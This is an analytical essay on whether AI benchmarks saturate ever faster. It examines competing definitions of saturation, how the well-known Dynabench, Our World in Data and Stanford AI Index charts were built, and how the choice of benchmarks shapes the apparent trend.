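# Do AI benchmarks saturate ever faster? How the answer depends on which benchmarks are counted

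## What does it mean to say that benchmarks saturate faster?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, photographs to label, or faults to repair in a computer program. Over the past decade or so, AI systems have matched the human score on one benchmark after another, and they appear to do so sooner after each new benchmark is released. A chart published with the Dynabench testing platform in 2021 made this observation famous. The International AI Safety Report has a similar chart covering 1998 to 2024. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) describes models as moving quickly from poor scores to better-than-expert scores on the recent benchmarks in that chart.

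People often take the shorthand claim that "benchmarks saturate ever faster" as evidence that AI progress is speeding up, but a benchmark saturating sooner is not the same as AI improving faster. The claim is also ambiguous because "saturate" has at least three meanings in current use, which can give saturation dates years apart for the same benchmark.

### One benchmark from release to retirement

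In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) add to the definition that a community of researchers must have adopted the dataset and metric as a common way to compare methods. Many tests barely meet this condition. In a 2022 count by Ott and colleagues, reprinted in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, 3,765 benchmarks had at least one reported result, but only 1,935 had results from three or more dates, so the others have hardly any history to plot.

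Where a benchmark has a history of scores, people usually track the running maximum, which is the highest score any system has reached by each date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls this line the "frontier envelope". It can combine scores from different systems, and it can't fall, because a weaker new model leaves the record unchanged. How steeply the line rises and when it crosses a level people care about are therefore more informative than the fact that it rises.

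MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a good example because its full history is on record. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students had gathered the questions from free online sources. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. The best system tested, UnifiedQA, scored 48.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%.

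Judging how good that is requires a human baseline, the score that researchers attribute to people on a benchmark and compare with AI scores. Hendrycks and colleagues found that crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, lower than either of those models. They estimated that experts would score 89.8%, without giving the test to a group of experts. They based this estimate on the scores of test takers at the 95th percentile of the real exams behind the questions (about 87% for US medical licensing questions), and made an educated guess where no exam data existed. AI developers later compared their models' scores with the 89.8% estimate.

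DeepMind's Gopher then raised the record to 60% in December 2021, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). Three months later, DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 67.6%, which *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) notes was already higher than experts had forecast for June 2023. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023. That December, Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gave 90.04% for Gemini Ultra, the first score above the estimated expert score.

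The time to human level is the time from a benchmark's release to the first AI score at or above its human baseline. For MMLU that is September 2020 to December 2023, or 39 months. This figure depends on how the model was prompted. Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% by writing out up to 32 chains of reasoning per question and taking the consensus answer where they agreed strongly enough. With five worked examples and a single direct answer, it scored 83.7%, below both the human baseline and GPT-4's score under the same conditions.

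After that, MMLU slowly went out of use. Lee (2026) writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting the number. Hugging Face replaced MMLU on its public leaderboard for open models with a harder revision that has ten options per question instead of four. Hendrycks himself helped write a much harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper on the new test, says it was created partly because models now exceed 90% on tests like MMLU.

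### Three things people mean by saturation

Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* calls a benchmark saturated when models reach the human baseline. By that definition, MMLU would have saturated in December 2023. This is the easiest meaning to put a date on, but a benchmark can still have plenty left to measure after models pass the human baseline. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reports that the best system of 2022 scored 84.3% on a test of answering questions about images, against a human baseline of about 80%, which left about 16 points to gain. Other tests have a human baseline but no maximum score. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from an institute that tracks AI progress, gives the example of measuring how much a model can speed up numerical programs, where a model can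 keep improving after it beats the human programmer.

In a second sense, a benchmark saturates when the best score comes near the highest attainable one. The threshold is above 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* and 80% in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025). A fixed percentage is a rather crude rule, because the highest attainable score is often well short of 100%. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts re-check 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.49% of the whole set contain errors, such as a wrong answer key or a question with no correct option. In the virology section the share was 57%. Lee concludes from the overall estimate that a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating.

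A model can score above that ceiling. If it guessed on every faulty question, it would still match the answer key about a quarter of the time, which adds 1.6 points. It may also have seen the faulty key in its training data, since Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Still, 93% is a far better estimate of the top of MMLU's scale than 100%. It also puts the expert baseline of 89.8% only three or four points below the top, so the first two meanings nearly coincide on this benchmark. They need not coincide on others, but their closeness on MMLU probably leads people to treat them as one.

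The third meaning concerns the models' scores relative to each other. A benchmark is saturated, on this view, when it no longer separates the best models. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, has reached that state. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard that the testing company has now archived, had the first model at 95.45% in September 2026 and the tenth at 93.18%. With 198 questions, one answer is worth half a point. The standard error of a score p on n questions, meaning the typical size of its random error, is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), which comes to about 1.5 points at 95%. For the difference between two such scores it is a little over 2 points, so the whole distance from first place to tenth is about what chance would produce. (For somewhat weaker models, Epoch AI worked with standard errors of 2 to 3 points on the same test.)

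*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) builds a saturation index on this idea, but also requires the tied models to be close to the benchmark's ceiling. A tie at a low score is called stagnation, and a new kind of model may break it. The definition deliberately excludes human baselines, since models can pass the human score and remain easy to tell apart.

How long GPQA lasted depends on what saturation means. The benchmark was released at the end of 2023. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that its o1 model had beaten experts with PhDs on the Diamond questions. If saturation means beating human experts, GPQA lasted under a year. But Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, argues in its podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that GPQA "was only really saturated in winter of 2025", which would mean it lasted about two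 years.

A hypothetical test of 1,000 questions is released in January 2022. The human baseline is 80%, and the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, so the highest attainable score is about 95%.

| Date | Best score | Fifth-best score | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 40% | 31% | Release |
| July 2023 | 81% | 70% | Best model passes the human baseline |
| January 2025 | 93% | 87% | Best score within 2 points of the maximum |
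| January 2026 | 94% | 93% | Top five within random error of each other |

This benchmark took 18, 36 or 48 months to saturate, depending on what "saturate" means. In January 2025 the leader is almost at the top of the scale, but its 6-point lead over the fifth model is more than four times the standard error, so the test still ranks models well. If an old benchmark is dated by the last row and a new one by the second, saturation will seem to have become more than twice as fast, even if the two score histories are identical. Any claim about a trend therefore has to use one meaning throughout.

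### Two claims that people run together

Suppose everyone agrees to use the time to human level. "Benchmarks saturate faster" can still stand for either of two claims:

- (a) Newer benchmarks are beaten sooner after release.
- (b) AI is improving faster.

Claim (a) is about tests and dates. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) states a version of it, saying that MNIST and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks of the early deep-learning era, drove progress for years, whereas the cycle now takes months. AI systems reached human level on GPQA in under a year, which fits, but they took 39 months on MMLU, so this is at best a tendency. Claim (b) is about the AI systems themselves, and it holds if the best systems gain more ability per year than they used to, on a scale not tied to any one test.

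The two are connected by the starting gap, the distance in ability between the best AI system at a benchmark's release and the level it would need to match the human baseline. On MMLU the gap was 41 percentage points, from 48.9% to 89.8%, but points are only a rough measure of ability, since getting from 85% to 90% may be much harder than getting from 50% to 55%. A test can also start near 0% with a small gap, if all its questions lie just beyond what current models can do. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends a starting score between 0.1% and 10%, which therefore doesn't ensure a large gap. It also includes advice from Ofir Press, a creator of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, who suggests widening the gap with questions so hard that models three times better would still score zero.

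If AI progresses at a steady speed, the time it takes to reach human level on a benchmark is the starting gap divided by that speed. Suppose AI gains 10 units of ability every year. A benchmark with a gap of 30 units then lasts three years, and a later one with a gap of 10 units lasts one year, so (a) is true and (b) is false. Now suppose the speed doubles to 20 units a year, and designers respond by doubling the gap from 20 units to 40. The old and new benchmarks both last two years, so (b) is true and (a) is false.

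Faster progress is therefore one of five possible sources of the pattern on the charts. The benchmarks chosen for a chart may have saturated faster than the rest. The data also end at a cut-off date, so a benchmark released a year before that date can only appear as saturated within a year or not yet saturated. Newer benchmarks may have had a smaller starting gap. Finally, the human baseline may represent crowd workers on one test and specialists on another, which changes how much the models had to improve.

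## How were the well-known charts made?

The best-known version of the claim is slightly older than the chart. In September 2020, Facebook researchers launched Dynabench, a web platform where people write test questions that a current model gets wrong. Their announcement, Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), states that benchmarks "have been saturating faster and faster". As evidence, it reports that researchers took about 18 years to reach human level on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits. They took about six years on ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs, and only about a year on GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks.

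In *Dynabench* (2021), the research paper on the platform of that name, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues wrote that models once took decades to pass estimates of human performance, but now routinely do so within a few years on newer datasets. The accompanying chart has one line per benchmark, each climbing towards a shared human level. It covers MNIST, ImageNet, GLUE, Switchboard (transcribing recorded telephone conversations) and two versions of SQuAD (answering questions about Wikipedia passages). The caption describes them only as popular benchmarks.

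Kiela and colleagues designed their chart to illustrate the need for better tests, not to measure the pace of AI. They credited faster computers and new algorithms with rapid progress in language processing, but they also held that the tests contained accidental regularities that made them artificially easy. Meta AI's announcement gives an example: when a question about a picture begins with "how many", the answer is frequently 2, so a model can score points without looking at the picture. Kiela and colleagues also pointed to models that scored above 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another. On later rounds of a similar test that people had written to fool such models, the best systems couldn't get past 50%, while guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%. The researchers saw a benchmark that saturated within a year as partly a sign of a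 weak benchmark, and their remedy was a platform that keeps collecting harder questions.

### From a research paper to TIME

By 2023 Kiela had moved to the company Contextual AI, and he and three co-authors considered their own plot "hopelessly outdated". They updated it in Contextual AI's blog post *Plotting Progress in AI*, whose image files date from July of that year. The post added newer benchmarks for language models and overlaid the old and new lines in one figure. They still opened by complaining that fixed benchmarks are a poor way to gauge AI, but they also mentioned, without objecting, that scientists and publications had been using the 2021 figure to demonstrate accelerating progress.

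TIME magazine used it that way a few days later. In *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, Henshall (2023) gave his version of the chart a title to the effect that AI is surpassing humans at new tasks at an increasing rate. In the rest of the article, he attributes AI progress to more computing power, more data and better algorithms. He does not discuss the quality of the tests, so readers who saw the chart there had no reason to think it showed anything except the speed of progress.

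The version that people now find most easily is probably Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024). It has 12 lines covering 1998 to 2023, and its data had not changed between April 2024 and November 2026. Our World in Data replaced the benchmark names with names of skills. GLUE became "Language understanding", its harder successor SuperGLUE became "Nuanced language interpretation", and MMLU became "General knowledge tests". These labels make the chart readable for people who have never heard of GLUE, but they can also lead readers to infer that a model that matches the human score on GLUE understands language as people do. Kiela and colleagues had warned against that inference.

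A separate line of charts appears in the international AI safety reports that governments commissioned. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reused the six original series, added newer benchmarks, and placed the result under a heading stating that general-purpose AI "has advanced increasingly rapidly". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) kept the chart, with MMLU, GPQA and BIG-Bench (a large collection of varied language tasks) as its newer entries. The capabilities chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) replaces this chart with a plot of plain scores from April 2023 to November 2025 on four benchmarks in programming, mathematics and science, using data from Epoch AI. The text still reports that leading systems match or exceed experts on many tests, but readers can't tell from the plot how long systems took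 to reach human level.

### One formula for every line

The benchmarks use different scoring rules, so their scores need a common scale before they can share a chart. Contextual AI published the formula:

scaled score = (score − human) / |start − human|

"Human" is the human baseline, and "start" is the best result among the systems tested in the benchmark's own paper. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so the bottom of the fraction is the number of points between start and human.

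On MMLU, for example, the human baseline is 89.8% and the starting score is UnifiedQA's 48.9%, so each model's difference from the human baseline is divided by 40.9 points. UnifiedQA therefore gets −1. Gopher's 60% is 29.8 points below the baseline, which gives −0.73. Chinchilla gets −0.54, GPT-4 gets −0.08, and Gemini Ultra, which scored 90.04%, gets +0.006.

Benchmarks scored by error rate need one more step, because lower scores are better. Without a correction, their lines would start at +1 and fall. The simplest correction is to subtract the error rate from 100%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives an error rate of 28.2% for the best system in the first ImageNet contest, in 2010, and 5.1% for the better of two people who attempted the task. These correspond to accuracies of 71.8% and 94.9%, a gap of 23.1 percentage points.

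Popular versions change the numbers on the axis but keep the shape of the lines. Our World in Data multiplies the values by 100, so its lines run from −100 to 0. *AI vs. Humans*, published on the chart-sharing platform Voronoi, sets human performance at 100%.

The formula has a side effect that matters a great deal when judging speed. Suppose two benchmarks both have a human baseline of 90%, and the best model now scores 80% on each. The starting score was 50% on the first benchmark and 30% on the second.

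- First benchmark: (80 − 90) / |50 − 90| = −10/40 = −0.25
- Second benchmark: (80 − 90) / |30 − 90| = −10/60 ≈ −0.17

The model is 10 points below people on both benchmarks, but the second line looks closer to the human level because its starting gap was 60 points, compared with 40 for the first. The chart scales every benchmark's starting gap to one unit, so both lines start at −1 at release, and the reader can't see which tests began close to human level.

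The steepness of a line therefore depends only on the time to human level. A line that starts at −1 and reaches 0 after T years has an average slope of 1/T. ImageNet took about six years, which gives a slope of about 0.17 per year, and GLUE took about one year, which gives a slope of about 1. Newer lines are both shorter and steeper, but these are the same piece of evidence, which people who look at the chart may count twice.

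The steeper line can even belong to the benchmark on which models improved more slowly. If models close a starting gap of 60 points in three years on one test and a gap of 20 points in two years on another, they gain 20 points a year on the first and 10 on the second. On the chart, the slopes are 0.33 and 0.5, so progress on the second test looks faster. The chart leaves out the size of the gap, so readers can't tell from it on which test models improved faster. Raw scores may not give the right answer either, because points are only a rough measure of ability.

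Where the line starts also depends on which systems the benchmark's creators tested. If they leave out the strongest system of the day, the line starts too low, and someone can make it jump by testing that system, even if AI has not progressed.

### The dates behind the lines

Contextual AI's post gives the formula but doesn't list the scores or the dates when models passed people. The table below reconstructs them for the 12 benchmarks in Our World in Data's version. Each benchmark's release date is that of the paper that introduced it. The human baselines are commonly cited figures from those papers, later studies and public leaderboards, and some may differ from the numbers behind the chart. The table gives only a year where the sources are no more precise. "Not beaten" means not beaten as of July 2023, and the times in those rows are the benchmarks' ages in that month.

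| Benchmark | Released | Human baseline | First beaten | Time to human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 1992 | 5.1% to 5.9% of words wrong | 2017 | 25 years |
| MNIST | 1998 | about 0.2% errors | 2016 or 2018 | 18 to 20 years |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 5.1% errors | 2015 | 6 years |
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 82.3% exact answers | 2018 | about 2 years |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | mid-2019 | about 14 months |
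| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | 86.8% exact answers | March 2019 | 9 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | around January 2021 | about 20 months |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | 95.6% | 2023, to within half a point | about 4 years |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 89.8% | Not beaten | over 34 months |
| HumanEval | July 2021 | none in its own paper | Not beaten | over 24 months |
| GSM8K | October 2021 | none in its own paper | Not beaten | over 21 months |
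| BIG-Bench Hard | October 2022 | 67.7% (average person) or 94.4% (best person) | Not beaten | over 9 months |

In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short scene. In HumanEval it writes small computer programs, and in GSM8K it solves school arithmetic problems. BIG-Bench Hard consists of tasks from BIG-Bench on which earlier models had done worse than the average person.

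Several of the charted dates are uncertain. Meta AI's figure of about 18 years puts human-level performance on MNIST in 2016, whereas Voronoi gives 2018. For GLUE, Meta AI's "about a year" points to 2019, and Voronoi gives 2020. The two-year difference hardly matters for MNIST, but the one-year difference nearly doubles the time GLUE took to reach human level. The earlier date is better for GLUE, since systems on its public leaderboard had passed the human score of 87.1 by the summer of 2019. Voronoi also gives 2018 for both versions of SQuAD, which is too early for the second.

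HellaSwag is a borderline case. Voronoi counts it as matched in 2023, when GPT-4 scored 95.3%, 0.3 percentage points below the human baseline. With a starting score of about 47%, that gap is −0.006 on the chart's scale, too small to distinguish from zero by eye.

The formula needs a human score, but the papers that introduced HumanEval and GSM8K did not measure one, so the makers of the chart must have found or assumed a number. On BIG-Bench Hard, the date when models reach human performance depends on which people they are compared with. The benchmark's paper already reported a model that scored above the average person. Contextual AI said models were still relatively far from human performance on the test, which fits the best person's score of 94.4% much better than the average person's.

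The oldest line, by contrast, is too short. The Switchboard recordings date from 1992, but Our World in Data has no data from before 1998. The line therefore begins at least six years late, and a reader would get at most 19 years from it instead of 25. Correcting this strengthens the contrast between old and new benchmarks.

Even so, the word "decades" in the 2021 paper rests on two benchmarks, Switchboard and MNIST. ImageNet, the third of the older tests, took six years. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with the 2021 paper, reports that MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet took several years to saturate, and that SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE took about a year. "Several years" understates 18 or 25 years, and "about a year" is rather short for SuperGLUE. Both papers describe benchmarks saturating faster, but the change looks smaller in *Dynatask*.

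### The lines stopped getting steeper

The times in the table's last column fall from 25 years to nine months for SQuAD 2.0, released in June 2018, then rise to about 20 months for SuperGLUE and about four years for HellaSwag. MMLU, which was unbeaten when the chart appeared, took 39 months. The other three unbeaten benchmarks were at most two years old in July 2023, so no time longer than two years could yet have been recorded for them.

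Kiela and his co-authors partly acknowledge this in Contextual AI's post, but the popular versions leave it out. They wrote that the curves for the newer tests were less steep, "albeit slightly", and attributed this to a change in how models were tested. The systems that beat SQuAD and GLUE had first trained on thousands of examples from the benchmark itself. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers increasingly gave a model no examples, or only a handful in the text of the question, so it had to rely on its earlier training. This is harder, so scores start lower and take longer to reach the human level.

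This makes the later part of the chart hard to interpret. A longer time to human level after 2019 doesn't show that AI was slowing down, since the models had to pass with much less preparation. Steep lines from 2018 and 2022 aren't directly comparable either, because the earlier ones show how quickly researchers could build a system for a particular test, while the later ones show how quickly general-purpose models came to handle a test for which nobody had specially trained them.

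The post claims that GLUE was saturated within a year of its introduction and SuperGLUE even faster, but systems took about 14 months to reach human level on GLUE and about 20 on SuperGLUE. The mistake is small, but it concerns the most natural comparison on the chart, because researchers built SuperGLUE as a harder replacement for GLUE, with the same kind of task and for the same kind of system.

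Kiela and his co-authors drew a more modest conclusion from the combined figure than the one in TIME's title. They wrote that the rate at which benchmarks go from introduction to solution still differs significantly from what it was before "the AI revolution". The table supports this comparison between two periods. Every benchmark from before 2010 took at least six years, and every later one that models had matched by 2023 took about four years or less. The claim that the rate is increasing is stronger, because it requires the times to keep shrinking within the recent period, and they did not among the benchmarks released from 2018 onwards.

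### Stanford's chart keeps the starting gap

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, has a similar-looking chart that is calculated differently. The version in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers 11 benchmarks from 2012 to 2025. It shows each year's best model score as a percentage of the human baseline, without taking the starting score into account, so 105% means a score 5% higher than the human one.

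In the earlier example, where the human baseline is 90% and the current score is 80%, both benchmarks now appear at 89%, because 80 divided by 90 is 0.89. The line for the benchmark that started at 50% begins at 56%, and the line for the one that started at 30% begins at 33%. The reader can see that the second benchmark started further below the human baseline, which Kiela's scaling hides.

Percentages of the human baseline also distort progress. A model that guesses randomly on MMLU scores 25%, which is 28% of the human baseline, even though the model knows nothing. Tests on which early systems already score high look nearly finished from the start. The ImageNet winner of 2010 would appear at 76% of the human level, even though it made more than five times as many errors as the human annotator. On Kiela's scale, the same system would be at −1, the bottom of the chart. Both placements are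 correct, but they give opposite impressions of how much work remained in 2010.

Readers can also easily mistake a relative figure for a raw score. Stanford HAI reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. The raw scores elsewhere in the same chapter are around 77%, so the near-100% figure must be relative to the human baseline. A reader who took it for a raw score would think that models could fix almost every bug in the test.

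The two charts share only four benchmarks: ImageNet, SQuAD 2.0, SuperGLUE and MMLU. Stanford's chart also includes graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate an ordinary computer. Models were still below the human baseline on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified when the 2026 edition appeared. Stanford's selection also changes over time. AI Index's *Technical Performance* (2024) left out several of the previous year's benchmarks because they were saturated.

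Stanford HAI accompanies the newest chart with a claim about speed, but words it differently in two parts of the same chapter. In the opening highlights, it writes that evaluations meant to be challenging for years are saturated in months. In the later discussion of benchmarks, it writes that tests designed to be harder often remain useful for only a few years. The later passage is about tests that can no longer be used to distinguish between models. The chart can't show when that happens because it plots only the best model of each year.

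## Would a different choice of benchmarks show the same trend?

Kiela's chart and Stanford's share only four benchmarks, and thousands of others appear on neither. If the ever shorter times to saturation reflect AI in general, they should also appear with a different set of benchmarks.

### How a benchmark gets onto a chart

A benchmark must be famous, have a published human score, and have results spread over several years to appear on this kind of chart. For the 2023 update, Contextual AI focused on "well-known" language benchmarks and found results with the help of Papers with Code, a website that collected record scores. These requirements are sensible because a trend line needs data, but each can skew the trend.

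Recent benchmarks become famous partly because models beat them quickly. The AI Index (2021) illustrated the speed of progress in language processing with SuperGLUE, on which systems had rapidly reached human level. A test on which models had made little progress could not have served as that example. By contrast, people remember MNIST, an older test, because researchers used it for so long, and they have forgotten many others of the same age. Selecting famous benchmarks therefore tends to pick recent tests that models beat quickly and old tests that took a long time to beat, which makes the trend steeper.

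Requiring a human score favours tests made of short questions, because it is cheap to have people answer them. MirrorCode, a recent test in which a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, has no measured human times. On Epoch AI's podcast, its developer, Tom Adamczewski, guessed that an engineer would need several weeks for one task that models can already do. It is unclear which way leaving out such long tasks biases the trend. If they take longest to saturate, leaving them out makes recent benchmarks as a group seem to saturate faster than they do, but models could already do many of MirrorCode's tasks before its release.

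Requiring results over several years excludes benchmarks that saturate almost at once and benchmarks that researchers abandon while scores are still low. In the 2022 count by Ott and colleagues, only about half of the benchmarks with any results had them from three or more dates. Some tests go from unsolved to solved with a single model, which leaves no trend to measure. Greg Burnham recalled on the same podcast that some supposedly hard mathematics tests were completely saturated when OpenAI's o1 came out. Excluding these tests makes saturation look slower than it is, while excluding the abandoned ones makes it look faster, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

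### Early tests of perception, later tests of text

All three charted benchmarks from before 2010 test perception of speech, handwriting or photographs. All nine from 2016 onwards consist of text, if computer code and school arithmetic count as text.

If perception tests took 15 years to beat in any decade and text tests took two, the chart would slope downwards even though nothing had sped up, because the perception tests came first. Comparing both kinds of test within one period would separate the effect of the date from that of the task, but no period here contains both, so we can only compare tests of the same kind. The time to beat perception tests fell from 25 years to about 19 and then to six, but the time to beat text tests did not fall steadily.

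Stanford's chart has less of this problem. Voronoi's *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks*, which redraws the chart's 2025 edition, includes visual reasoning and multimodal understanding among its eight tasks, along with several text tests.

### The trend with and without the oldest tests

Nine of the 12 benchmarks on Kiela's updated chart have a usable time to human level, counting MMLU's 39 months and treating HellaSwag's near miss as a pass. The other three have no single agreed human baseline. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the nine times against release date gives the average percentage change in time to human level for each later year of release. The calculation below uses 19 years for MNIST, the middle of its range.

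| Benchmarks included | Number | Change in time to human level per year of release | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a usable time | 9 | 10% shorter | 14% to 5% shorter |
| Without Switchboard and MNIST | 7 | 8% shorter | 24% shorter to 10% longer |
| Language tests only | 6 | 20% longer | 32% shorter to 111% longer |

The decline is clear with all nine tests, and the estimate hardly changes without the two oldest. But the decline among the remaining seven, shown in the second row, depends on a single image test, ImageNet, which is the only one of them from before 2016. Removing it as well leaves the six language tests, and the trend changes sign.

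The ranges are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the benchmarks were independent, and SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0 are two versions of one test. The points do support the conclusion that the two tests from the 1990s lasted several times longer than any test released since 2016. They don't show whether times have been getting shorter or longer since 2016.

### Benchmarks that Kiela's chart omits

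Adding benchmarks is a better check than removing them because it can fill gaps in the chart. The five below are well documented, but they too are famous, and they aren't a random sample.

| Benchmark | Released | Time to human level | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 2010 | about 9 years | Beaten, no longer a test for leading models |
| Visual question answering (VQA) | 2015, revised 2017 | about 6 years, or 4 from the revision | Beaten, no longer a test for leading models |
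| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | about 5 years | Nearly solved, with two successors |
| GPQA | November 2023 | about 10 months | Top models too close to tell apart |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 9 months | Beaten, best score 84.6% by February 2026 |

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as an alternative to the Turing test. Each question asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy, but with "small" in place of "large" it means the suitcase. A program gets one of the two versions at random, so any trick that ignores the key word scores 50%.

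No system did much better than chance at a 2016 contest, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) lists the first score much better than chance as 57.1%, in 2018. Systems then reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, so nearly all the progress came in the last two of the nine years. Nine years may understate the time to saturation, because Kocijan and colleagues expect people to score close to 100% and would not call anything much lower human level.

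GLUE, which systems beat in about 14 months, contained a version of the same challenge. In 2018, systems did no better on that part than they would have by always giving the most common answer, and by June 2019 the best score on it was 89.0%. The problem lasted about nine years if we count from Levesque's proposal, but little more than one if we count from GLUE. Some of the short times on the charts may therefore belong to problems that are older than the benchmarks containing them.

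VQA, in which a system answers questions about pictures, is a perception test from about the same time as the first charted text test. In the 2016 challenge, the best system scored 66.47 and people scored 83.30, according to *Open-Ended Visual Question-Answering* (2016). In August 2021, a team at Alibaba announced the first score above the human baseline, 81.26 against 80.83 on the revised version. *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) described the system that November. Systems took only about two years to pass the human baseline on SQuAD 1.1, a text test released a year after the original VQA. In this pair, at least, the kind of task seems to have mattered a great deal.

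ARC-AGI-1 is the clearest counterexample to the idea that recent benchmarks saturate quickly. François Chollet designed it to measure how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. That year a $600,000 prize for passing 85% attracted more than 1,430 teams, and the best open-source entry reached 53.5%. OpenAI's o3 scored well above that in December, at about $4,500 per puzzle.

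The table's figure of five years comes from comparing o3 with an average crowd worker, who solves 77% of the public puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) mentions two people who scored 97% and 98% on a private set. The best model had only just passed 96% by February 2026, so by those two people's standard the test lasted more than six years. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* calls the test "effectively saturated", and ARC Prize now treats it as an early version in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

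Models passed the average human score much sooner on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the format but has harder puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* puts the average participant at 53% or lower, a score that GPT-5.2 and an enhanced version of Gemini 3 Pro passed by the end of 2025. Vahdati and colleagues give 60% for the average participant, which Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed by February 2026, 11 months after the benchmark's release. Because the two ARC tests share a format, this drop from five years to less than one is better evidence of shortening times than a comparison of MNIST with GLUE. But it is only one pair, and the second test came out after developers had found the methods that worked on the first.

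GPQA was one of the quicker benchmarks to reach human level, which is the measure the charts use. It is sometimes offered as a recent benchmark that lasted, but Burnham's figure of two years is the time to full saturation. Burnham credits the effort behind it, since experts reviewed each question and tried answering one another's. In Epoch AI's own runs on the Diamond questions, scores rose gradually, from 42% for GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 to about 76% for o1 in December 2024 and 87% for Grok 4 in July 2025.

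Some older tests were also beaten quickly. In 2011, a neural network outscored people on a German traffic-sign benchmark within about a year of the benchmark's release. The charts omit this perception test, and their only entry from that period is ImageNet, which took six years to beat.

### What the extra tests do to the trend

The Winograd challenge and VQA were slow to saturate, but both are fairly old, so they are consistent with older tests taking longer. Adding the Winograd challenge to the six language tests changes the fitted trend in time to saturation from an increase of 20% a year to a decrease of 13%. Because one extra test reverses the result, neither fit is strong evidence for or against faster saturation.

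Adding all five tests in the table to the seven charted ones from ImageNet onwards gives a decrease of 13% a year, with a range from 21% to 4%. This looks firmer than the result from the seven alone, but it depends on GPQA and ARC-AGI-2, which are included only because models have already beaten them. Equally recent tests that models haven't yet beaten are left out. Without GPQA and ARC-AGI-2, the decrease is 10% a year, and the range again includes no change.

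Benchmarks from the same year also differ a lot in how long they last. SuperGLUE, HellaSwag and ARC-AGI-1 all date from 2019, and they lasted about 20 months, four years and five years respectively. If lifespans fell by 10% a year, a threefold difference would take about ten years to build up, but it already exists among these benchmarks from a single year. Someone charting only one benchmark from 2019 could therefore make lifespans seem to shrink or grow by choosing which one to plot.

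### What developers choose to show

Future charts will draw on the results that AI developers publish, and developers decide which results to feature. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. It records every benchmark in the main press release or blog post but excludes the longer technical documents. Of these announcements, 112 featured at least one benchmark, and together they featured 231 different ones.

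Few benchmarks were widely shared between announcements. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of just one model. The most popular, the 2025 edition of the American mathematics competition AIME, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the fifteenth most popular in only 16.0%. Some of this variation is to be expected, because the 139 releases include systems that generate images, sound or video as well as text. Still, a benchmark that appears only once provides a single data point, which can't show a trend unless somebody else tests other models on it.

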